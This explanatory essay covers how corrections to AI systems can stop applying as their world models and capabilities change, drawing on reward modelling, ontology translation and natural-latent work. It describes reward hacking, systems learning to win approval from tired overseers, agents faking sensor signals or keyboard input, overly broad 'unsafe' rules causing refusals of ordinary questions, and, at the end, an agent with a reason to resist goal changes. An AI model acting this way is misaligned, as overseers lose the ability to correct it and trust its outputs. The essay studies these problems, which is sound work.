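# Why human corrections can stop applying as an AI system's concepts and capabilities change

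## What a correction depends on, and two ways it can stop applying

People can correct an AI system's behaviour with a label, a rating, an instruction, a written rule, a round of retraining or a shutdown. The overseer is whoever judges the behaviour and issues the correction, usually a person or a team but sometimes another AI model that people trust with the job. Each correction is based on the system as it is at the time, but the system keeps changing. It may come to represent the world using different concepts, or become so good at some task that no overseer can tell its good work from bad. In either case, the old correction can remain formally in force but no longer protect what it was meant to protect.

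Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to get limescale off a bathroom wall, and the assistant suggests mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which gives off chlorine gas. A rater, someone the developer pays to judge answers, marks this answer as unsafe, and the developer trains the assistant on that mark along with many others. The rater wants the assistant to stop giving any advice that could poison people. Whether one mark on one answer helps achieve this broader goal depends on four things.

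The rater has to see what matters. In the bathroom case, that takes careful reading and a little chemistry, and a rater who didn't know the chemistry would approve the answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly says that overseers in general need to understand enough to recognise when they should act, and to have enough control over the system to do so. One of its examples is a senior radiologist who audits a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The paper warns that badly designed oversight can make such a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

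The rater's concept has to pick out the right cases. "Unsafe" must cover the poisonous mixture but exclude the advice to use bleach by itself with the window open. If the developer's guidelines define the word too broadly, the assistant will refuse ordinary questions about cleaning.

A correction also depends on the system having something inside it that corresponds to the concept. An AI system predicts what will happen using an internal representation called its world model, and the things and features that make up that model are its ontology. Training makes answers like the marked one less likely, and what counts as "like" depends on those features. If an assistant has a feature for toxic fumes, training may tie the mark to that feature. In an assistant without one, training will tie the mark to whatever else the bad answers had in common, perhaps the word "bleach". Both assistants would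 stop giving this particular answer, so the rater could not use it to tell them apart. The essay *clarifying alignment fundamentals* treats this kind of correspondence, between a being's concepts and the world they describe, as central to AI alignment, and traces some of the field's deep difficulties to its failure.

Last, the link between the mark and that internal feature has to hold in later cases, including questions no user has asked yet.

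All of this assumes that the system is corrigible, meaning that it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who give them. Corrigibility is separate from the four dependencies and doesn't guarantee that they hold. An assistant could accept every correction and still apply them to the wrong things, because its world model contains nothing that matches what the overseer meant.

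### How ratings reach the model

Developers need scores for far more answers than people could ever read, so they commonly train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. An initial version of the assistant produces two answers to each prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. (The mark on the bleach answer would enter in this form, as a loss to whatever answer stood beside it.) The developers then fit a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To get from choices to numbers they rely on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer *a*₁ to answer *a*₀ depends only on the difference between their true scores *R*\*:

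P(*a*₁ preferred to *a*₀) = σ(*R*\*(*a*₁) − *R*\*(*a*₀)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero point. If both answers in a pair are dangerous, annotators still choose the less dangerous one, and the comparison doesn't record that both are unacceptable.

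The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can run through a great many prompts without anyone reading the answers. The raters influence this stage only through the reward model, which learned from pairs of answers written by the initial version of the assistant. With every training step, the assistant moves further from that version.

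A reward model is one kind of proxy, meaning something a developer can compute that takes the place of what the developer wants. Fixed rules that check an answer's format or correctness can also serve as proxies, and so can a second language model acting as judge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the idea formally. A true reward function *r*\* expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent doesn't know *r*\*, so it optimises an approximation *r̂* instead. The definition also assumes that, given *r*\*, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. This means the designer's preferences shape the proxy, but inside knowledge of that particular environment does not. Real developers do know something about where their products will be used, but the assumption describes the rater fairly well, since the rater judged a bathroom answer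 with no idea what the assistant would be doing a year later.

Optimisation tends to exploit differences between the proxy and the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as inevitable. That is close to true by definition for a policy (the system's rule for choosing what to do) that is optimal against a flawed proxy. A weak policy may never find the flaw, which is one reason a proxy can appear to work for years and then fail on a better system.

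### Three changes that people run together

An assistant can misbehave after correction for at least three different reasons, which need different fixes. People usually describe all of them by saying the training "didn't generalise".

One way a correction can stop applying is that the system's concepts change. Suppose the early assistant's world model represents household products such as bleach, descaler and drain cleaner, and training tied the warning to a pair of them. A later version, trained on far more chemistry, works in terms of concentrations, acidity and reaction rates, and no longer has a single concept for bleach. The correction doesn't specify the concentration at which the warning starts to apply, because the rater never had to think about concentrations. This ontology shift breaks the correspondence between the overseer's concept and something inside the system, since the feature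 that carried the warning has gone or has split into several. This happens even though the later assistant knows more about chlorine than the early one did.

The standard example in the theoretical literature is more drastic. In an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work first appeared, programmers build a system to make diamond and treat carbon atoms as basic, but the finished system then discovers nuclear physics. The forum's entry on ontological crises compares this to a believer losing faith in God. The believer's goals came from the old view of life and have to be rebuilt to fit the new one. The entry mentions Peter de Blanc's 2011 proposal for translating goals from an old ontology into a new one, and it warns that a change of ontology could go unnoticed until something goes wrong. That seems a real worry with a language model, because its answers can keep using the word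 "bleach" after the concept behind it has changed.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis at the University of Tartu, defines the underlying problem as connecting a system's goals to different ontologies so that the goals keep the same effect when the ontology changes. It argues that researchers have treated a family of problems of differing difficulty as a single problem. One wide category in that family is changes of granularity, which includes the bleach case. There the new ontology is a finer-grained version of the old one, and a chemist could quickly write out the translation. There is also an argument that language models should have less trouble than the imagined diamond maker, because a system that learns from human text may pick up human concepts along with the words. That argument is plausible for concepts that people use all the time, but weaker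 for concepts that a system works out for itself in fields where people have no settled words.

A correction can also stop applying when the system meets new situations with its old concepts intact. Suppose a swimming-pool company starts using the assistant, whose knowledge of chemistry hasn't changed. An employee asks how to clear cloudy water, and the assistant suggests stirring acid into the bucket with the chlorine granules. Its world model contains everything needed to predict the toxic gas this would produce, but every marked example took place in a kitchen or a bathroom, and training never linked the warning to pools. The correction has failed to carry over to later cases, while the other three dependencies still hold. This failure is comparatively easy to repair, because any competent rater who reads the pool answer will mark it unsafe, and the developer can add the mark to the training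 data.

Sometimes a new situation exposes a gap in the overseer's concept rather than the system's. Certain water-treatment plants deliberately combine an acid with a chlorine compound, inside equipment built for it, to make a disinfectant. The raters' concept of "unsafe" was clear enough for mixing chemicals in a bathroom, but it doesn't settle whether explaining the process to an operator at such a plant is unsafe. The developer has to decide what "unsafe" should mean for professionals before anyone can extend the correction to them.

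The remaining change is that the system starts to produce work the overseer cannot judge. Suppose the same plant asks the assistant for software to control its dosing pumps and gets back several thousand lines of code, which may contain a fault that sends two chemicals down one pipe. The rater's idea of "unsafe" is as good as before, and the assistant may well have an internal feature that matches it, but the rater can't find the fault, so the overseer can no longer see what matters. The capability gap is how far a system's ability exceeds its overseer's on a given task. It can differ between tasks, so an assistant may write worse poems than its overseer but much better pump software.

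The gap comes from a lack of time as well as skill. An engineer with a free week might find the fault in the pump code, but most overseers don't have a free week. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes what could follow. An alert overseer may scrutinise a plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve it quickly, accepting any fluent explanation. Developers commonly use such approvals to train the next version, which can then become better at winning approval from tired people. On this account, the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". The paper argues that this loop is possible but doesn't measure it. In the swimming pool case, the overseer hasn't given the needed correction but still can, whereas with the pump software the overseer keeps giving corrections and some of them are wrong.

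In practice these changes occur together, since a system often becomes more capable partly by acquiring a better world model. A rough way to tell them apart is to show the failure to a competent overseer with plenty of time. If the overseer still can't say whether the answer is acceptable, and knowing more chemistry or doing more reading would settle it, the problem is a capability gap. If the facts are clear and the overseer still hesitates, the concept needs refining. If the overseer sees at once that the answer is bad, the fault is in the system, either a lost correspondence or a failure of carry-over, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

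Researchers have proposed three remedies. Re-specification means restating the goal or the rules, or collecting fresh human judgements, after the system has changed. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) suggests a strict form of this, in which a human expert must agree to changes in a system's model of its domain before they take effect. Interpretability checks examine the model's internals to see whether the feature a correction relied on is still there and still means the same thing. Bounded capability growth limits how fast a system improves, so that people have time to test it and renew their corrections.

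That time now seems to be getting shorter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it shows little about the work that overseers find hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

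## A corridor with a fifth square: translating a goal into a new world model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to translate goals between ontologies, with an example small enough to follow by hand. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and pushing against an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

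Most people would tell the agent to walk to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc allows one other, less plausible reading, in which the agent stops one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. Finding a procedure that reaches the sensible answer is difficult because the agent's goal is defined in terms of a square in a corridor that doesn't exist.

The designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, for instance "receive the right-end signal as often as possible". A change of ontology wouldn't affect that goal, because the set of possible signals stays the same. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, has this kind of goal. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory, because people who build agents care about the environment, and a signal is only a proxy for it. An agent that wanted the right-end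 signal could get it by taping a photograph of the end wall over its camera.

### How the translation works

De Blanc treats both corridors as finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of hidden states, here the squares, which the agent doesn't observe directly. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The whole model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action *x*, written *T*ˣ, and one table of sensor probabilities, *A*. Each column corresponds to a state and lists the probability of each next state (in *T*ˣ) or each sensor reading (in *A*). In the old corridor's table for moving right, the column for square 2 has a 1 beside square 3 and zeros elsewhere.

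To carry the goal across, de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones. The map runs in this direction because the agent's utility function *U*, which is 1 for the right end and 0 for the rest, is defined only on the old squares. To value a new square, the agent finds the corresponding old square and looks up its utility. This gives a utility function on the new squares, written *U*∘φ. The map can be uncertain, in which case it gives the probability that a new square corresponds to each old square. The new square's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

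De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the squares makes no difference. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. To make this precise, he adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to predict what happens when it moves right in the new corridor. It could translate its new square into an old one, make the move in the old model and translate the result back. The detour should give about the same answer as the new model does directly. That leads to four requirements, where the subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new:

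- φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ for every action
- φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to *T*₀ˣ for every action
- *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁
- *A*₁φ⁻¹ should be close to *A*₀

(The formula displayed in the paper puts an extra map in front of each sensor term. Those tables have the wrong dimensions to multiply together, so the list above follows the paper's prose.)

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

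*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

This is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who expects *q* when outcomes follow *p*. It is zero when the two are the same. If the agent is certain to land on square 2 and the approximation gives that square a 50% chance, the divergence is 1 bit. With the roles swapped it is infinite, because the approximation now gives zero probability to something that happens half the time. De Blanc treats the models' own tables as true and the translated ones as approximations. He sums the divergences over all the columns and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

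He searched with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until it can find no more. Different runs got stuck at different solutions. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
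| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave old square 4 a utility of 1 and every other square 0, so the new squares get utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent walks to the right end, as it should.

Even this best map fits poorly in the middle of the corridor. An agent on new square 2 that moves right will reach new square 3. In the old model, the same move goes from old square 2 to old square 3, which translates back to new square 4 with a probability of 71.5% and to new square 3 with a probability of only 28.3%. The old corridor is one square shorter, so the prediction usually skips a square. Translating to the old model and back nearly recovers the starting square at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square maps back to itself with a probability of only 27.6%. De Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers the starting information therefore doesn't hold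 for the middle square.

### If the goal had been the third square

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent's sensor can identify it in both corridors. Suppose the designer had instead wanted the agent on the third square, perhaps because there was a charging point there. De Blanc doesn't try this goal, but the row for old square 3 in his φ gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent therefore goes to the fourth square and stays there.

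That may or may not be what the designer wanted. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the second from the right, so the designer never had to choose between the two descriptions. If the charging point is three squares in from a door on the left, the agent should be on new square 3. If it is next to the last square on the right, the agent should be on new square 4. The procedure settles the question by matching the structure of the two corridors, which contains no information about charging points.

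The value of 0.496 is a problem too. It began as uncertainty about which old square the middle new square corresponds to, but in *U*∘φ it measures how much the agent wants to be there. An agent with these utilities would be indifferent between the middle square for certain and a gamble with a 49.6% chance of the fourth square and otherwise nothing, a trade-off nobody asked the designer about either.

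The same φ handles some other goals well. If the designer had wanted the agent to be anywhere between the two ends, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.999, 1 and 0, where the 0.999 is a rounding error. So how well a goal translates depends on the concept behind it as well as on φ.

A near-even split like the one in the middle column could warn the designer that there is a question to answer, but it would be easy to miss. Once the agent has combined φ with *U*, 0.496 looks like any other utility, and the agent heads for the fourth square, whose column shows no uncertainty. If the translation had scrambled the goal completely, the agent might behave strangely enough for someone to notice, whereas this agent walks to a plausible spot near the right end and waits.

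### Objections to the method

De Blanc calls his procedure ad hoc and says it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and isn't computationally tractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states form a continuum. Developers couldn't apply the procedure directly to a language model because they have no list of the model's states.

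In a forum thread titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical, and worried that an agent might behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but its total score is symmetrical because each model serves in turn as the true distribution. The reader's worry therefore applies more to the separate terms than to the total.

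Another objection made on the forum is that some agents would never have an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent has a fixed prior, meaning a set of hypotheses and starting probabilities that it can reweigh but never replace, and its designers defined its utility function in terms of that prior. The agent can't abandon its ontology, so when observations surprise it, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to describe them in the old terms. In the corridor, it might explain the extra step as its wheels occasionally slipping. Its utility function would still apply without translation.

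That seems right about such agents, but it doesn't help the designer much. The utility function still applies to the agent's picture of the world, but that picture may no longer match reality in the way the designer assumed. De Blanc's own practical suggestion is close to the fixed-prior design. A programmer would specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. This works only if the family includes the ontology the agent later needs.

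### When a concept is sure to translate

The concept "between the ends" carried over to the five-square model, but "the third square" didn't. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept is certain to carry over, whatever the new ontology is.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model explains the observations with hidden variables, called latents, which play the part of concepts. Alice and Bob may use completely different latents, but they give the same probability to everything they could observe in *X*₁ and *X*₂. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. The answer involves two conditions:

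- Mediation: once you know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂. Everything the two parts have in common goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature well by measuring either of two small regions some distance apart, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other, so temperature also mediates. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

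If both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because redundancy means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each contain the information in Alice's latent. Bob's latent mediates between these two parts, so it must contain everything they share, including the information in Alice's latent.

Naturalness is also necessary. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation trivially because once you know *X*₁, you can't learn any more about it from *X*₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

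Suppose two cameras film the corridor, each showing only whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That three-way distinction is a natural latent over the two pictures, because you can read it off either one and it accounts for everything they have in common. "The third square" isn't a natural latent, because neither picture distinguishes it from the second. If the old and new models assign the same probability to each picture, the theorem guarantees that "the right end" will translate, but not that "the third square" will.

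The theorem also holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree, unless the bias is close to a half. On average, knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

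But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when you can compute the same quantity from either observation alone, and the two observations are independent once you know its value. Many things people want a correction to protect, such as whether a patient really consented to a treatment, are hard to determine from any one piece of evidence.

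### What happens when the predictions differ

Assuming that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ causes trouble, because an agent usually changes its ontology when the old one predicts badly. An agent that models the corridor as four squares expects to reach the right end three steps after leaving the left end, and it discovers the fifth square when that doesn't happen. Alice and Bob only need to agree on the observations that the concept is about, so a concept tied to things the old model already predicted well can still be translated safely. As the capability gap widens, fewer concepts meet this condition. If an AI system gets much better than its overseer at predicting which mixtures of chemicals are dangerous, the two will disagree most about the hard cases, where the overseer most needs "dangerous" to carry over.

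Two agents can make nearly equal predictions and still have very different concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth posted in 2024, gives an example in which two agents model a cable that carries a million bits. One is almost sure that the cable works, so that the output matches the input exactly. The other is almost sure that it is broken, so that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler measure, which is very little for a system of a million bits. Yet the natural latent for the first agent is the entire million-bit message, while for the second it is empty, because input and output share no information.

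If the second agent then watches the cable and sees the output match the input, each matching bit doubles the odds that the cable works. After about 50 matches it will consider the two views equally likely, and a few more will convince it that the cable works. A small amount of evidence can therefore lead an agent to replace its concepts with very different ones.

Some readers of the post thought this was right, because a single clever experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and a theory of concepts should allow for that. Others doubted that realistic agents would blend two incompatible models when they could keep both and assign a probability to each. A July 2024 addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* offers a partial fix. Wentworth proved that if agents construct their latents by drawing each variable afresh given the others, there is a limit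 on how far apart two agents' latents can be. The limit gets looser as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. Similar predictions are therefore weak evidence that a cleverer system has kept the overseer's concepts, though none of this shows that it will lose them.

### Whether trained networks arrive at the same representations

The theorem identifies concepts that have to translate, but which concepts real systems use is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that humans and AI systems largely converge on the same concepts. Part of that evidence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If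 that were true, ontology shifts should become milder as AI improves, because each new system's concepts would be close to the last one's.

Most of the later work is about how to measure the similarity. To compare an image network with a language network, researchers give images to one and the matching captions to the other. Each network turns its input into a long list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the arrangement of all the points. Neighbourhood measures find each input's nearest neighbours (usually ten) in each network and count how many are the same.

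Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the raw scores favour bigger networks. Two unrelated networks get a CKA score above zero, and that score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For neighbourhood measures, chance overlap depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 1% for networks of any size. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

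To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data would produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The more capable networks matched more closely in which inputs they placed near each other, but they didn't match in the distances between inputs. Gröger and colleagues see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

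Other results are less encouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the shared architecture, and training makes the models less similar. This is a serious problem for the idea that networks become similar by learning about the same world. But CKA is one of the measures whose trend mostly disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' correction, and comparing shared neighbours in trained and untrained networks would be more informative. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network, so the models alone probably don't explain the similarity.

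The neighbourhood result also has difficulties. Researchers have found that shared neighbours become much rarer when they test on larger sets of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes this partly to the test becoming stricter as the set grows, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million inputs are far closer together than the ten nearest among a thousand. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and neighbourhood measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

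Most of these tests also leave out actions and people, which both matter for corrections. De Blanc's models include actions, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in networks that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored. The overseer is usually a person, so agreement between two networks isn't enough. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that, if the hypothesis holds for people too, larger and more broadly trained models should match recordings of brain activity better. Even a good match would be far from showing that a model and a person share a particular concept, such as "unsafe".

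If the neighbourhood result does hold for concepts like that one, a new model would place the rater's bleach answer near most of the same answers as the old model did, so the warning should spread to the same closest cases. But distances differ between models, so the result doesn't settle how far the warning should spread. De Blanc's φ has the same difficulty with the middle square, which could belong with either of its neighbours.

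## The diamond maker: finding the goal, and the people who may correct it, after a shift

De Blanc could match his two corridors because he had a complete list of the squares in each. With a more complicated agent, the designer may not know which part of the agent's world model stands for the thing it is supposed to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the ontology identification problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, works through it with an agent that has unlimited computing power and whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

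The entry uses diamond because people can define it exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Using diamond avoids the difficulty of explaining something like happiness to a machine, but the designer still may not know what carbon is ultimately made of or how the agent's world model represents it.

### Where to look for diamond

AIXI, the ideal agent that pursues a reward signal, learns by considering every computer program that could turn its actions into its sensor readings and rewards, and it gives more weight to programs that have predicted well so far. The designer knows that a program's output predicts what the agent's webcam will send, but doesn't know what anything else in the program means. The best predictor might model every atom on Earth, but the designer doesn't know the model's format, and there is no general rule for working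 out how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because pictures are easy to fake, like the right-end signal in the corridor.

The designer could instead allow only hypotheses with a known format. Suppose the designer knows chemistry but not nuclear physics, and builds an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. In its world model, every carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure diamond, the agent counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

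When the agent starts work in our universe, its instruments pick up the effects of atomic nuclei and quantum physics, which none of its hypotheses contain. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe of classical atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would actually do. This is a larger version of the corridor case, where an agent with a fixed set of hypotheses could attribute the extra step to slipping wheels.

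According to the entry, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks also behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but is indifferent to everything that happens in them. So the agent in effect values only diamond made of indivisible carbon. Once the evidence comes in, it acts entirely on the tiny remaining probability that such carbon exists.

The designer wanted the agent to switch to a nuclear model, work out that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons surrounded by electrons, and go on counting those. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding. According to Arbital, nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That claim seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc's map works for small models.

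Arbital expects this problem to arise much sooner than the next discovery in fundamental physics, because an agent can find a more efficient way to represent diamond without learning any new physics. Suppose the diamond maker starts by listing every atom, then finds that it can save memory by storing a crystal as one repeating unit plus the crystal's dimensions. Its world model now has very few type-6 objects with four neighbours, so its count of diamond falls almost to zero, although every diamond is still there. A realistic agent would also switch between levels of detail, representing an aeroplane by its wings when thinking about flight and by its atoms when thinking about corrosion. According to the entry, nobody has worked out how to do probability theory with such a multi-level model, even with unlimited computing power.

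### What counts as carbon

Rebinding raises questions that better physics can't answer. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same kinds of bonds, so it can make up a diamond, but it is heavier and radioactive. Carbon-14 counts as carbon if the agent rebinds "carbon" to nuclei with six protons, but not if the agent also requires six neutrons. A designer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have had a view on whether carbon-14 should count.

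Yudkowsky's other example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning someone whose interests matter a great deal. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds are made of parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has only some of them. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and can't use recursive language, but it can plan and feel empathy. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would settle that disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

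So translating the goal involves some decisions about values, which the agent shouldn't make alone. Arbital suggests separating these decisions from the rest of the translation. A formal method might carry the goal over to the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, and pick out the unclear ones for people to decide. De Blanc's map handles the clear cases fairly well but has no step for referring the unclear ones to people.

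### Four ways to find the goal again

One proposal is to restrict the agent to hypotheses that a person could read but that could still describe any environment. Arbital gives the example of dynamic Bayesian networks, diagrams of how variables cause one another over time. In a causal model, the designer can at least refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", which isn't possible with an arbitrary program. The hope is that the best model in such a language would already contain diamond as one of its categories. But the best network might simulate some quite different program, and the designer would again have to find diamond inside an arbitrary program.

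Another approach is to write a program that searches the world model for anything matching a description of diamond, and to run it again after every update. The designer then doesn't need to know in advance which category will turn out to be diamond, but the description can easily be too narrow or too loose. The entry's sample describes carbon as something made of six smaller things of each of three kinds, bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. If the smaller things are protons, neutrons and electrons, this unintentionally leaves out carbon-14. A looser description that mentioned only the four neighbours and the tetrahedron would also match silicon, whose crystals have the same structure as diamond.

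The programmers could also inspect the world model themselves and point to the diamond in it. They might have to repeat this after every ontology shift, so it works only if they can read the updates as fast as the agent makes them, or if most updates don't change the relevant level of the model. According to Arbital, that might be true of a limited system running on well-understood algorithms. Modern neural networks are harder to read, and inspecting them takes special tools.

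The last and most natural proposal is for the agent to ask the programmers when it isn't sure whether carbon-14 counts. People then make the decision about values, as they should. But the agent has to find the programmers, and "programmer" is also a concept in the old ontology. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose goals describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but which can now find only quantum fields. It would have to ask a programmer what a programmer is in the new ontology, but it needs that answer to find one.

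The designer could try to stop this regress by defining programmers in terms of what the agent senses, for example as whoever types at a certain keyboard. But the agent could fake the typing with a machine that presses the keys, and the definition would fail as soon as someone replaced the keyboard. Arbital suggests instead that the agent might identify its programmers as the agents that caused its code to exist. This would pick out the right people in simple cases, but it would also pick out an earlier AI system that had written some of the code, and a programmer who had since left to work for a competitor.

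A critic who commented on the entry thought the whole problem came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the world model by hand, which everyone agrees wouldn't work for real goals. The critic argued that a realistic agent would learn what "programmer" means from experience and could repeat that learning after its model of physics changed, though its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust by themselves. The critic did accept that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

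The critic seems right about the clear cases. Physicists could still identify their colleagues after learning about quantum fields, and a system that learns from human text would probably manage the same. But an agent could know everything about the departed programmer and still need someone to tell it whether her instructions count, and it can't determine who should tell it by asking her.

### What a corrigible agent has to do

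If people can't be sure of specifying the goal correctly, they need to be able to change it later. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what this requires of an agent. It should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault
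- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents

Ordinary goals work against all of these. An agent that wants diamond expects to make less of it if the programmers change its goal, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it knows that they never meant it to want diamond.

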